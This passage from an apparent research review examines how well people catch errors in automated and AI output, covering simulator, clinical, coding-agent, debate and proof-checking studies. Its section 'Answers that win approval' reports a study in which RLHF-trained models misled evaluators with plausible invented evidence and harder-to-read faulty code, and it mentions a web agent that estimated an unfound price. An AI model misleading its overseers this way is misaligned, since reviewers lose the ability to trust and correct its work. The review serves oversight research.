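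In the three aided groups, 43, 50 and 36 percent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. In the unaided group, 13 of the 14 students identified the same fault correctly. At the unaided group's failure rate, 3 of the 42 aided students would have got it wrong, but 18 did. Most of those 18 probably had the skill to get it right.

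The simulation hid each reading until the student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds and recorded the click. The experimenters had worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could tell whether a student had opened all of them. Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

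When the aid was wrong, students who caught the error opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who missed it, but spent much longer on each one. Both groups had spent about the same time per reading while the aid was right, and the students who missed the error simply kept to that pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students had kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to what they saw.

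The extra time may be a result of noticing the error, since people stop to think when they see a contradiction. It therefore can't be used to identify careful reviewers in advance. On the first 18 faults, there was no difference in time between the students who later caught the error and those who missed it.

Students mostly learned to check more efficiently over the session. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93 percent of the essential ones. Counting clicks would have been misleading here too, because the drop could look like growing carelessness. On the hardest faults, however, which required testing the system's response as well as reading its gauges, students whose aid also carried out the repairs often skipped the tests.

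In the last 40 minutes everyone worked without the aid. The aided students diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had at the start, and faster, so a loss of diagnostic skill can't explain why they had missed the error. But students whose aid had controlled the system for them got slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range by hand, while those who had kept doing it themselves got better. The effect was weak, but it appeared after only two hours.

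### Asking people what they had seen

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether people had looked without taking anything in. All 88 students used the most automated of the three aids. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the experiment, adds that students had to pass a 45-minute trial of diagnosing faults unaided before they could take part.

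The session ended with a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
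- One had opened all of them and reported the contradiction correctly, but had followed the aid anyway and could not clearly explain why.

Three of the four who had looked at the evidence without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. The flow was far too low. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but 4 could recall everything they had checked.

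Memory may account for some of this. A student who has just accepted a diagnosis may remember a reading as fitting it, even if they saw the true value a minute earlier. But the first experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on memory, because the students who missed the error had not slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid.

These cases complicate the distinction Jovchevski and colleagues draw between failing to look and deferring after looking. From a log of clicks alone, the four inattentive students would seem to have deferred to the aid, but they had probably never noticed that there was anything to decide.

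Experts can also look at something without noticing it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), a paper on breast imaging, describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 percent of the radiologists failed to notice it. Unlike the students, who missed what they were supposed to be checking, the radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla.

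### What a first failure changes

Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one. Among those who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after twenty.

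The early failure also made students' trust in the aid drop sharply, and their trust then recovered slowly as the aid kept being right. But they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92 percent for students who had seen no failure. A researcher using only a trust questionnaire could have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off, even though the students were still checking just as much.

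The lesson may be narrow, though. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 students on a version of the same simulation. All were told that the aid could fail, and half also saw it fail during training, when it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults. In the main session, the aid first missed an alarm at the tenth fault, and 80 percent of the students who had only been told about failures did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed another alarm three faults later, the rates were 22 and 18 percent, so one failure in the main session had taught the first group about as much as the training had taught the second.

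But neither group had learned to check the aid's diagnoses. Both opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and when the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which students who had met false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful for missed alarms. These experiments qualify the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review that training does not prevent automation bias. They suggest that experiencing a failure makes people check for failures of that kind, while a warning does little to make them check.

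This means an experimenter can measure only once how each person responds to the system's first failure. The result is an error rate for a group, and a precise rate takes many people. With 9 errors among 44 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 34 percent. In experiments where the system is often wrong, nearly all of the data come from people who have already seen it fail. They may make far fewer errors than people who meet a system's first mistake after a year of reliable use.

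### When checking is too much trouble

Some of the students who skipped readings may have decided that a full check was not worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people that tested this idea. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time gave them suggestions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5 percent of the time, so most people could do the task if they made the effort.

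The researchers varied how much work it took to check the AI's suggestions. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Seeing the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

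The path helped only when it was easy to follow. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information, but people given them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people given no explanation. In another version, the highlighting turned blue where the path crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, and because the blue marked the error, they had little left to check themselves.

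In the fourth experiment, 114 people each worked at two rates, earning 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. If people catch more errors when a correct answer is worth more, some of their misses at the lower rate must have come from lack of effort. An experimenter who isn't sure whether reviewers are unable or unwilling to check can therefore raise the reward and see whether they improve. If they don't, the experimenter still can't tell, because the reviewers may already have been trying their hardest.

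Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. This could well explain why some of the life-support students left readings unopened. It is a poor explanation for those who opened every reading and missed what it showed, since they made the effort to check without benefiting from it.

### Experts given wrong advice

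Expert clinicians have sometimes done well and sometimes badly when experimenters gave them wrong advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of two treatments, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. For two of the six patients, these suggested doses were dangerously high or low.

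The doctors said they would stop the AI from giving the unsafe doses in 83 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92 percent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. The higher figure probably overstates how well they did, because they had also asked for a senior opinion in about 40 percent of cases before seeing any advice. They rarely changed their minds when the nurse urged them to.

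The radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did much worse. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Because the radiologists always had a suggestion, the difference reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

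The two designs differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. The doctors had to commit to a dose before they saw the AI's, and the unsafe doses were extreme. The radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while they were still deciding, and a mammogram rated one category too high or too low can look plausible. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients.

Festor and colleagues had usable eye-tracking data for 19 of the doctors. These doctors made 37 percent more fixations on unsafe advice than on safe advice, but did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor. The researchers took this to mean that the doctors had not gone back to investigate why the advice might be unsafe. But the doctors had examined the patient and chosen a dose a few minutes earlier, so they could check the AI's dose against their own from memory, which would leave almost no trace in the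 eye-tracking data.

Gaze is more informative when the reviewer can see the evidence throughout. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 clinically trained people looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could open a card with directions on where to look in the image. When the advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often than people without it, and spent longer looking at the X-ray. This suggests that they were comparing the two, though, as with the gorilla, people can look at an image and still miss what is in it.

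Clinicians' own accounts of their checking are less reliable. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), a companion to the intensive-care study, how useful doctors rated the AI's explanations was unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

### Checking the work of AI agents

In the life-support experiments, students knew exactly which readings made up a complete check. People who use an AI agent usually have to work out for themselves what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

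In one task, for example, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 cases with usable results.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
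|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two further cases, people fixed the defect without examining a specific risk in this way. Doing something extra was a poor sign of a successful check, since people did so in 65 of the 71 cases. The type of activity mattered much more, as people fixed the defect in 65 percent of the cases where they examined a specific risk and in 6 percent of the others. In five cases they had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not realise what it meant, much like the students who opened the right readings.

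Some of the failures were probably due to lack of skill. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. The study had no unaided group, so it is unclear who could have written correct code alone.

Most of the other measures did not reliably show whether people had dealt with the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure. Time did distinguish them, with people spending 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but the longer time included repairing the defect. People who caught it also spent a larger share of their time not typing. Software that measures engagement by counting keystrokes would have scored those pauses as inattention, though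 people may have been reading or thinking.

Failures also seemed to affect people for less time here than in the life-support simulation. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference may not be real. If it is, people may have learned to respond when a test fails, because the supplied tests had shown the earlier failure. That does not help with a defect that passes every test.

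Agents also record their steps, which is supposed to help people oversee them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people use a web-browsing agent's records in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

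In the second experiment, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's steps. They often accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". They recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so this comparison is only suggestive.

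For the third experiment, the researchers built the list into a new interface, with links from each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants could use the web freely, so they could redo a task themselves. They judged 73 percent of the answers correctly with the old interface and 77 percent with the new one. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. One reason may be that the interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when that record was wrong.

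### Which records are evidence of a check

A record is evidence that a reviewer checked the work if it would probably have looked different had they not checked. Most automatic software logs do not meet this standard, though some could with a little extra work.

| Record | Good evidence of a check | Appearance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and tests | The reviewer tried something that would have exposed a likely error | The reviewer reran a supplied example or asked the system to check itself |
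| Time | The reviewer slows down when an output is wrong, compared with their own usual pace | The reviewer spent a long time on the task overall |
| Sources opened | The reviewer can also report what the source contained | The source was open on the screen |
| Reasons given | The reviewer cites a fact that only the source could have supplied | The reviewer calls the process reasonable |

A gap in the log of what a reviewer opened is often more informative than a complete log. If a figure appears in only one document and the reviewer never opened that document, they did not check the figure. This inference holds only if the log covers every way the reviewer could have learned the evidence, including earlier reading and prior knowledge.

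A log is also useful only if it varies between reviewers. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who later caught the false diagnosis had been opening 89 percent of the relevant readings, while those who missed it had been opening 49 percent. In the 2012 experiment nearly everyone opened nearly everything, so the same kind of log could not separate the two groups. If an office starts to penalise staff for leaving documents unopened, they could respond by opening every document, and the log would no longer show who reads them.

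The time record requires some wrong outputs, which an organisation can supply by planting errors. The organisation should stop timing when the reviewer reports a problem, so that time spent on repairs doesn't count as checking. It will also need several planted errors for each reviewer, because the time people take varies a good deal between documents.

An organisation can take a small random sample of approvals and ask the reviewers what they saw, without planting any errors. The questions have to be ones that a reviewer can't answer from the output alone. For example, if a summary says that a contract runs for five years but leaves out the notice period in the same clause, asking about the notice period shows whether the reviewer read the contract.

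## Reviewers who cannot do the task themselves: what could justify acceptance?

The students in the life-support experiments had passed a test on every fault, so missing an error was evidence that they had not checked carefully enough. We can infer less when a patient misses an error in a diagnosis or a manager misses one in a legal opinion. They may have checked as carefully as they could and had no way to see what was wrong.

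The usual scores mean something different for reviewers who cannot do the task themselves. Their initial answer may be a guess, as in the earlier example, so relative self-reliance measures how firmly they stick to that guess, and sensible deference to a much better system counts as complete overreliance. A more useful comparison is with the score they would have got by accepting everything. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after talking to an AI model, but the model's own answers were right 75 percent of the time, so accepting all of them would have produced a higher score.

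A low rate of caught errors can also have several causes. A person may never doubt an answer, doubt it without checking, check it and miss the error, or find the error and use the answer anyway. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate scepticism, verification and reliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Nearly all of the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and few measured the steps before it. When reviewers lack the necessary knowledge, they will miss many errors even after checking, so telling them to be more careful won't help much, but they can still admit that they don't know.

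### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from an AI model. The advice was nearly always wrong, because the researchers had chosen details that rarely appear in online text.

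In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 percent of the questions and people with it declined 6 percent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The other three experiments also paid some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without participants asking for it.

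| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid groups, the number of correct answers fell by more than half with the AI. Answering questions they would otherwise have skipped could not have lowered that number, so people must also have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, unpaid participants also rated theirs much higher with the AI, at 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it.

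Paying for accuracy helped a little. Paid participants asked for advice less often and got more answers right when the AI was available, which suggests some people had doubts they ignored when nothing was at stake. But they still did badly. In the fourth experiment, the average paid participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about 3 cents without it and nothing if they had declined every question.

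Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the drop in "I don't know" answers. Whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe, and these participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Under the payment rule, following advice beats declining whenever the advice is right more than half the time. The researchers also put the questions to three leading models, which were often right on all but the hardest question. Participants advised by one of those models might have done better never to say "I don't know".

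The experiments therefore show that when an AI fails on questions people cannot check, people don't notice and stop using what they do know. The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, or whether people who had seen the AI fail would be as ready to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the effect with advice that is usually right.

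Errors that arise naturally can produce a different pattern. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used AI models to work through ten medical scenarios. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. They would have scored higher by blindly accepting the models' best answers, so something also went wrong in the conversation, in what people told the model or what they took from its replies.

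### Testing non-experts on questions that experts can score

To measure how well people judge answers beyond their own knowledge, a researcher needs someone else who knows the answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) builds on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called *sandwiching*. The experimenter chooses a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can without help from specialists, whose knowledge is used only to score the result. The design imitates a future in which AI systems know more than the people who supervise them.

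In their trial, people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. They were right 57 percent of the time alone and 75 percent when they could question a model, which scored at most 66 percent by itself. On questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to consult, people scored 49 percent alone and 77 percent with the model, which scored at most 67 percent by itself. Some participants questioned the model about each option separately, as true or false, and cleared the conversation in between so that it could not simply repeat itself.

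The trial counted only four people for each task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each task because that person did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. People supervising a system on questions that nobody has answered would not have that help.

People could have made these gains without being able to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a person knows 40 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a total of 55 percent. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right in 60 percent of those cases, they will score 76 percent. Both scores are close to the real results on the exam questions, yet this person only has to recognize which answers they know and never judges the model's.

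Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This is weak evidence, because the longer conversations may have been about harder questions. The strategy works less well as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with a model that had answered exactly three of them correctly beforehand. Only 72 people (38 percent) correctly answered the question the model had got wrong, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right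 answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, people had found contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. That method depends on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong, and a better model may give wrong answers without doing so.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. They read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each answer online for about 20 minutes, which came to about 16 hours per person. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75 percent were again correct. Their final accuracy was 74 percent, or 73 percent if the model had also suggested what to look up. They did no better than someone who accepted every answer unread.

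Another ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73 percent, and two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106. Their scores show that some people without specialist training could do much of this task with a search engine and enough time, so whether a reviewer "cannot do the task" depends partly on what the employer allows them to use. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held people back.

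### Answers that win approval

How many errors people catch also depends on how the system presents them. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, usually through a second model that predicts those ratings. This training could make the model's answers more accurate, or it could only make them more convincing.

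Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had people judge a model's answers from before and after such training, without telling them which version they were reading. For questions about a long story, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each. For programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes and could run tests. With more time they could have done the tasks themselves, but the limit put them in much the same position as someone who couldn't.

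Training barely improved the answers, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the reading task, from 47 to 70 percent in another, and from 30 to 48 percent in programming. People did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time on the programs. After training, the model supported wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests the students wrote.

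Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 87 percent of cases, and the model that scored the answers was not given the stories at all. The model being trained therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct. When they fixed these faults in one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the gap between score and accuracy disappeared.

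Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, so the original figures still describe how those readers responded to those answers. It is now doubtful that ordinary training produces such answers. The original result still matters for measuring reviewers, because the same people missed about 50% more errors when the answers became more persuasive, so a catch rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

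### Two AI systems arguing in front of a judge

Some researchers hope to help non-experts judge answers through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. The idea is that a lie should be harder to defend than to expose. A judge who could not have found a flaw alone may still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Each question offered one true and one false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, chosen without regard to which was true,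 accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but accuracy was still not far above chance. The percentages are based on 92 people, so the true figure after debate could plausibly be from about 47 to 68 percent. The gap between the final scores of the debate group and the single-advocate group could also be due to chance. Combining several people's judgments, with more weight for the confident ones, did better, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

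Judges who were more confident were right somewhat more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61 percent of judgments were right after the debate, but 74 percent were right when the judge rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organisation could act only on these high-confidence judgments and send the rest elsewhere. Low confidence would then serve as the "I don't know" that people were so reluctant to give in the film experiments.

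However, accepting an AI's answer would have worked far better than judging a debate. Carro and colleagues also put the same questions to five other AI models, without a debate or any instruction to hold a false belief, and these were right 85 to 93 percent of the time. The comparison is unfair, because debate is meant for cases in which nobody can trust a model to answer honestly. But debate has to become much more effective before it can help people who have a model with a good record. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges using any such method did better than simply consulting a leading model that chose its own answer.

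Their own simple version had mixed results. Half of the people in their first experiment read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. These people did better than the others on the question the model got wrong, and their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but this was still below the model's 75 percent.

### Passages from the source, or an explanation

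Many AI tools extract a fact from a document and give the user something to check it against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support. In their experiment, 162 people each judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two groups could not open the article, so they had to rely on what the tool showed them.

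The last three rows of the table are calculated from the group averages and are approximate.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judged correctly | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| *d'* | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

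Overall accuracy hardly differed, but people who read the explanations accepted 60 percent of the wrong answers, three times as many as people who read the passages. A manager who looked only at the first two rows would miss this and choose the explanations. The explanations also increased readers' trust in the AI that had produced the answers, but not in the explanations themselves.

The similar values of *d'* suggest that explanations had little effect on people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones and mainly made them more willing to accept answers. If so, the choice between passages and explanations depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Per 100 answers, people shown passages would accept about 12 fewer wrong answers than people shown explanations, but would reject about 10 more correct ones. That is probably a good trade for a medical database. For summaries and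 lists, which draw on more of an article, the full text gave better results than explanations did.

The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people because participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced objections instead. Asking the model for arguments for and against the answer might mislead people less, and Irons and colleagues recommend testing that.

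### A track record on similar cases

None of these aids made non-experts reliable judges of single answers, so non-experts have to base acceptance mainly on evidence about the source. The most direct evidence is a measured track record. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that people who have a system's track record should usually go by it, since those who tried to do better than a system that was right 75 percent of the time mostly failed.

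Reviewers most need a record of the system's accuracy for cases that nobody can score, and those cases can't contribute to one. A model that is right about well-known films may be wrong about the vehicle in an Italian comedy, the film question that all three leading models got wrong. An organisation can partly address this by scoring the system separately on its hardest cases, seeing how quickly accuracy falls, and telling reviewers where the system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions helped people find errors in three tasks, whereas general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

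The record also has to be based on correct answers rather than user approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a log of approvals would have shown the model improving by as much as 14 points while its answers hardly got better, because every wrong answer a user approved would have counted in its favor.

### A second source

Someone who cannot check an answer can ask another source and see whether it agrees. How much this helps depends on how often the two sources make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1 percent of cases and both right in 81 percent, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 1.2 percent of the time. If the second system repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong in 5 percent of cases and both right in 85 percent. An agreed answer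 is then wrong 5.6 percent of the time, more than four times as often as a reviewer who assumes independence would expect.

AI models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text, so if a detail is missing from the internet, asking another model is unlikely to help. Using copies of one model is worse still. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold true beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss debates in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels that mixed different models. In panels of copies, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Outvoted copies abandoned a right answer 17 percent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9 percent of the time. In mixed panels, outvoted judges were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

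A reviewer can miss errors even with an independent source if they consult it with the first answer in mind. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment could search the whole web, yet their research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those were wrong. The researchers suspect that finding support for any one claim in an answer made people surer of its conclusion. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking the second source the original question, without mentioning the first answer, and then comparing the two answers. An organisation can measure how independent its sources are by testing both on cases with known answers and counting how many of the first one's errors the second repeats.

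### Spot checks by experts

An organisation can also pay specialists to examine a sample of outputs, so that everyone else can rely on the result. How well this works depends on how well the specialists spot errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a paper on an AI system that rates teaching videos, reports a test in which experts caught 44 percent of planted errors and objected to 10 percent of correct ratings. If 5 in 100 ratings were wrong, these experts would flag about 12 of the 100, and only about two of those would be real errors.

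A clean audit is less reassuring if the auditors can miss errors. Lijo's figure of 352 drafts without an error, which gave 95 percent confidence that the error rate was low enough to stop checking, holds only if the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 44 percent, they need about 800 drafts with no detected error for the same confidence.

Experts may do no better in other fields. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), trained annotators of sleep recordings could not, on average, reliably tell an AI's correct annotations from its incorrect ones. An expert can also end up judging work outside their speciality without anyone noticing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written criticisms of research papers. For three of the criticisms, one scientist wrote that they were not an expert in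 the analysis procedure, "but this critique seems reasonable". These judgments would count as expert approval in the audit's totals, though the scientist was judging by how the argument sounded, as a layperson would.

In a better spot check, the expert works out the answer before seeing the system's, on a sample small enough to be practical. This takes more time per case but doesn't depend on the expert noticing errors in a finished draft. It can still miss errors that the expert and the system share, for example because both learned from the same mistaken textbook. Checking some of the sample against later outcomes, where there are any, can reveal these errors.

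### A proof that a computer has checked

Mathematics has the strongest substitute for redoing the work. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the purest case of a reliable check, because the verdict does not depend on any person's or model's opinion of the argument.

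In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), and the mathematician Gil Kalai also wrote about the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner to another on a shape with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, which has six faces, no two corners are more than three edges apart. The conjecture was that the largest such distance never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions, so it could not grow extremely fast. The disproof passed the Lean checker, so nobody has to retrace its steps to know that they are valid.

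Readers still have to know what the steps prove. To refute the conjecture, the formal statement must be that for every polynomial there is a shape whose longest trip exceeds it. A careless version might require only one polynomial and one shape whose longest trip exceeds it. The cube would prove that version, since its longest trip is three edges, which is more than the constant polynomial 2. Lean would accept the proof, because it checks whether the steps are valid, not whether the statement is the one mathematicians care about. The definitions matter too, because if the formal definition of an edge left some edges out, trips would seem longer than they are.

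Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof, but it requires knowledge of the subject. A reader without that knowledge can rely on specialists to read the statement and its definitions, which takes much less trust than relying on them to check a long argument. It helps if someone other than the author of the proof writes the statement, preferably beforehand. An AI that misunderstood the conjecture could make the same mistake in both the statement and the proof, and the two would still match.

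Few other subjects allow a check this strong, and even when one does, people may lack what they need to perform it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI systems that carry out research and found released code for 83 percent of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 percent. Physical experiments provide a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but someone has to interpret the measurements. After an automated laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, other scientists questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

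## Testing whether the ability to check has been lost

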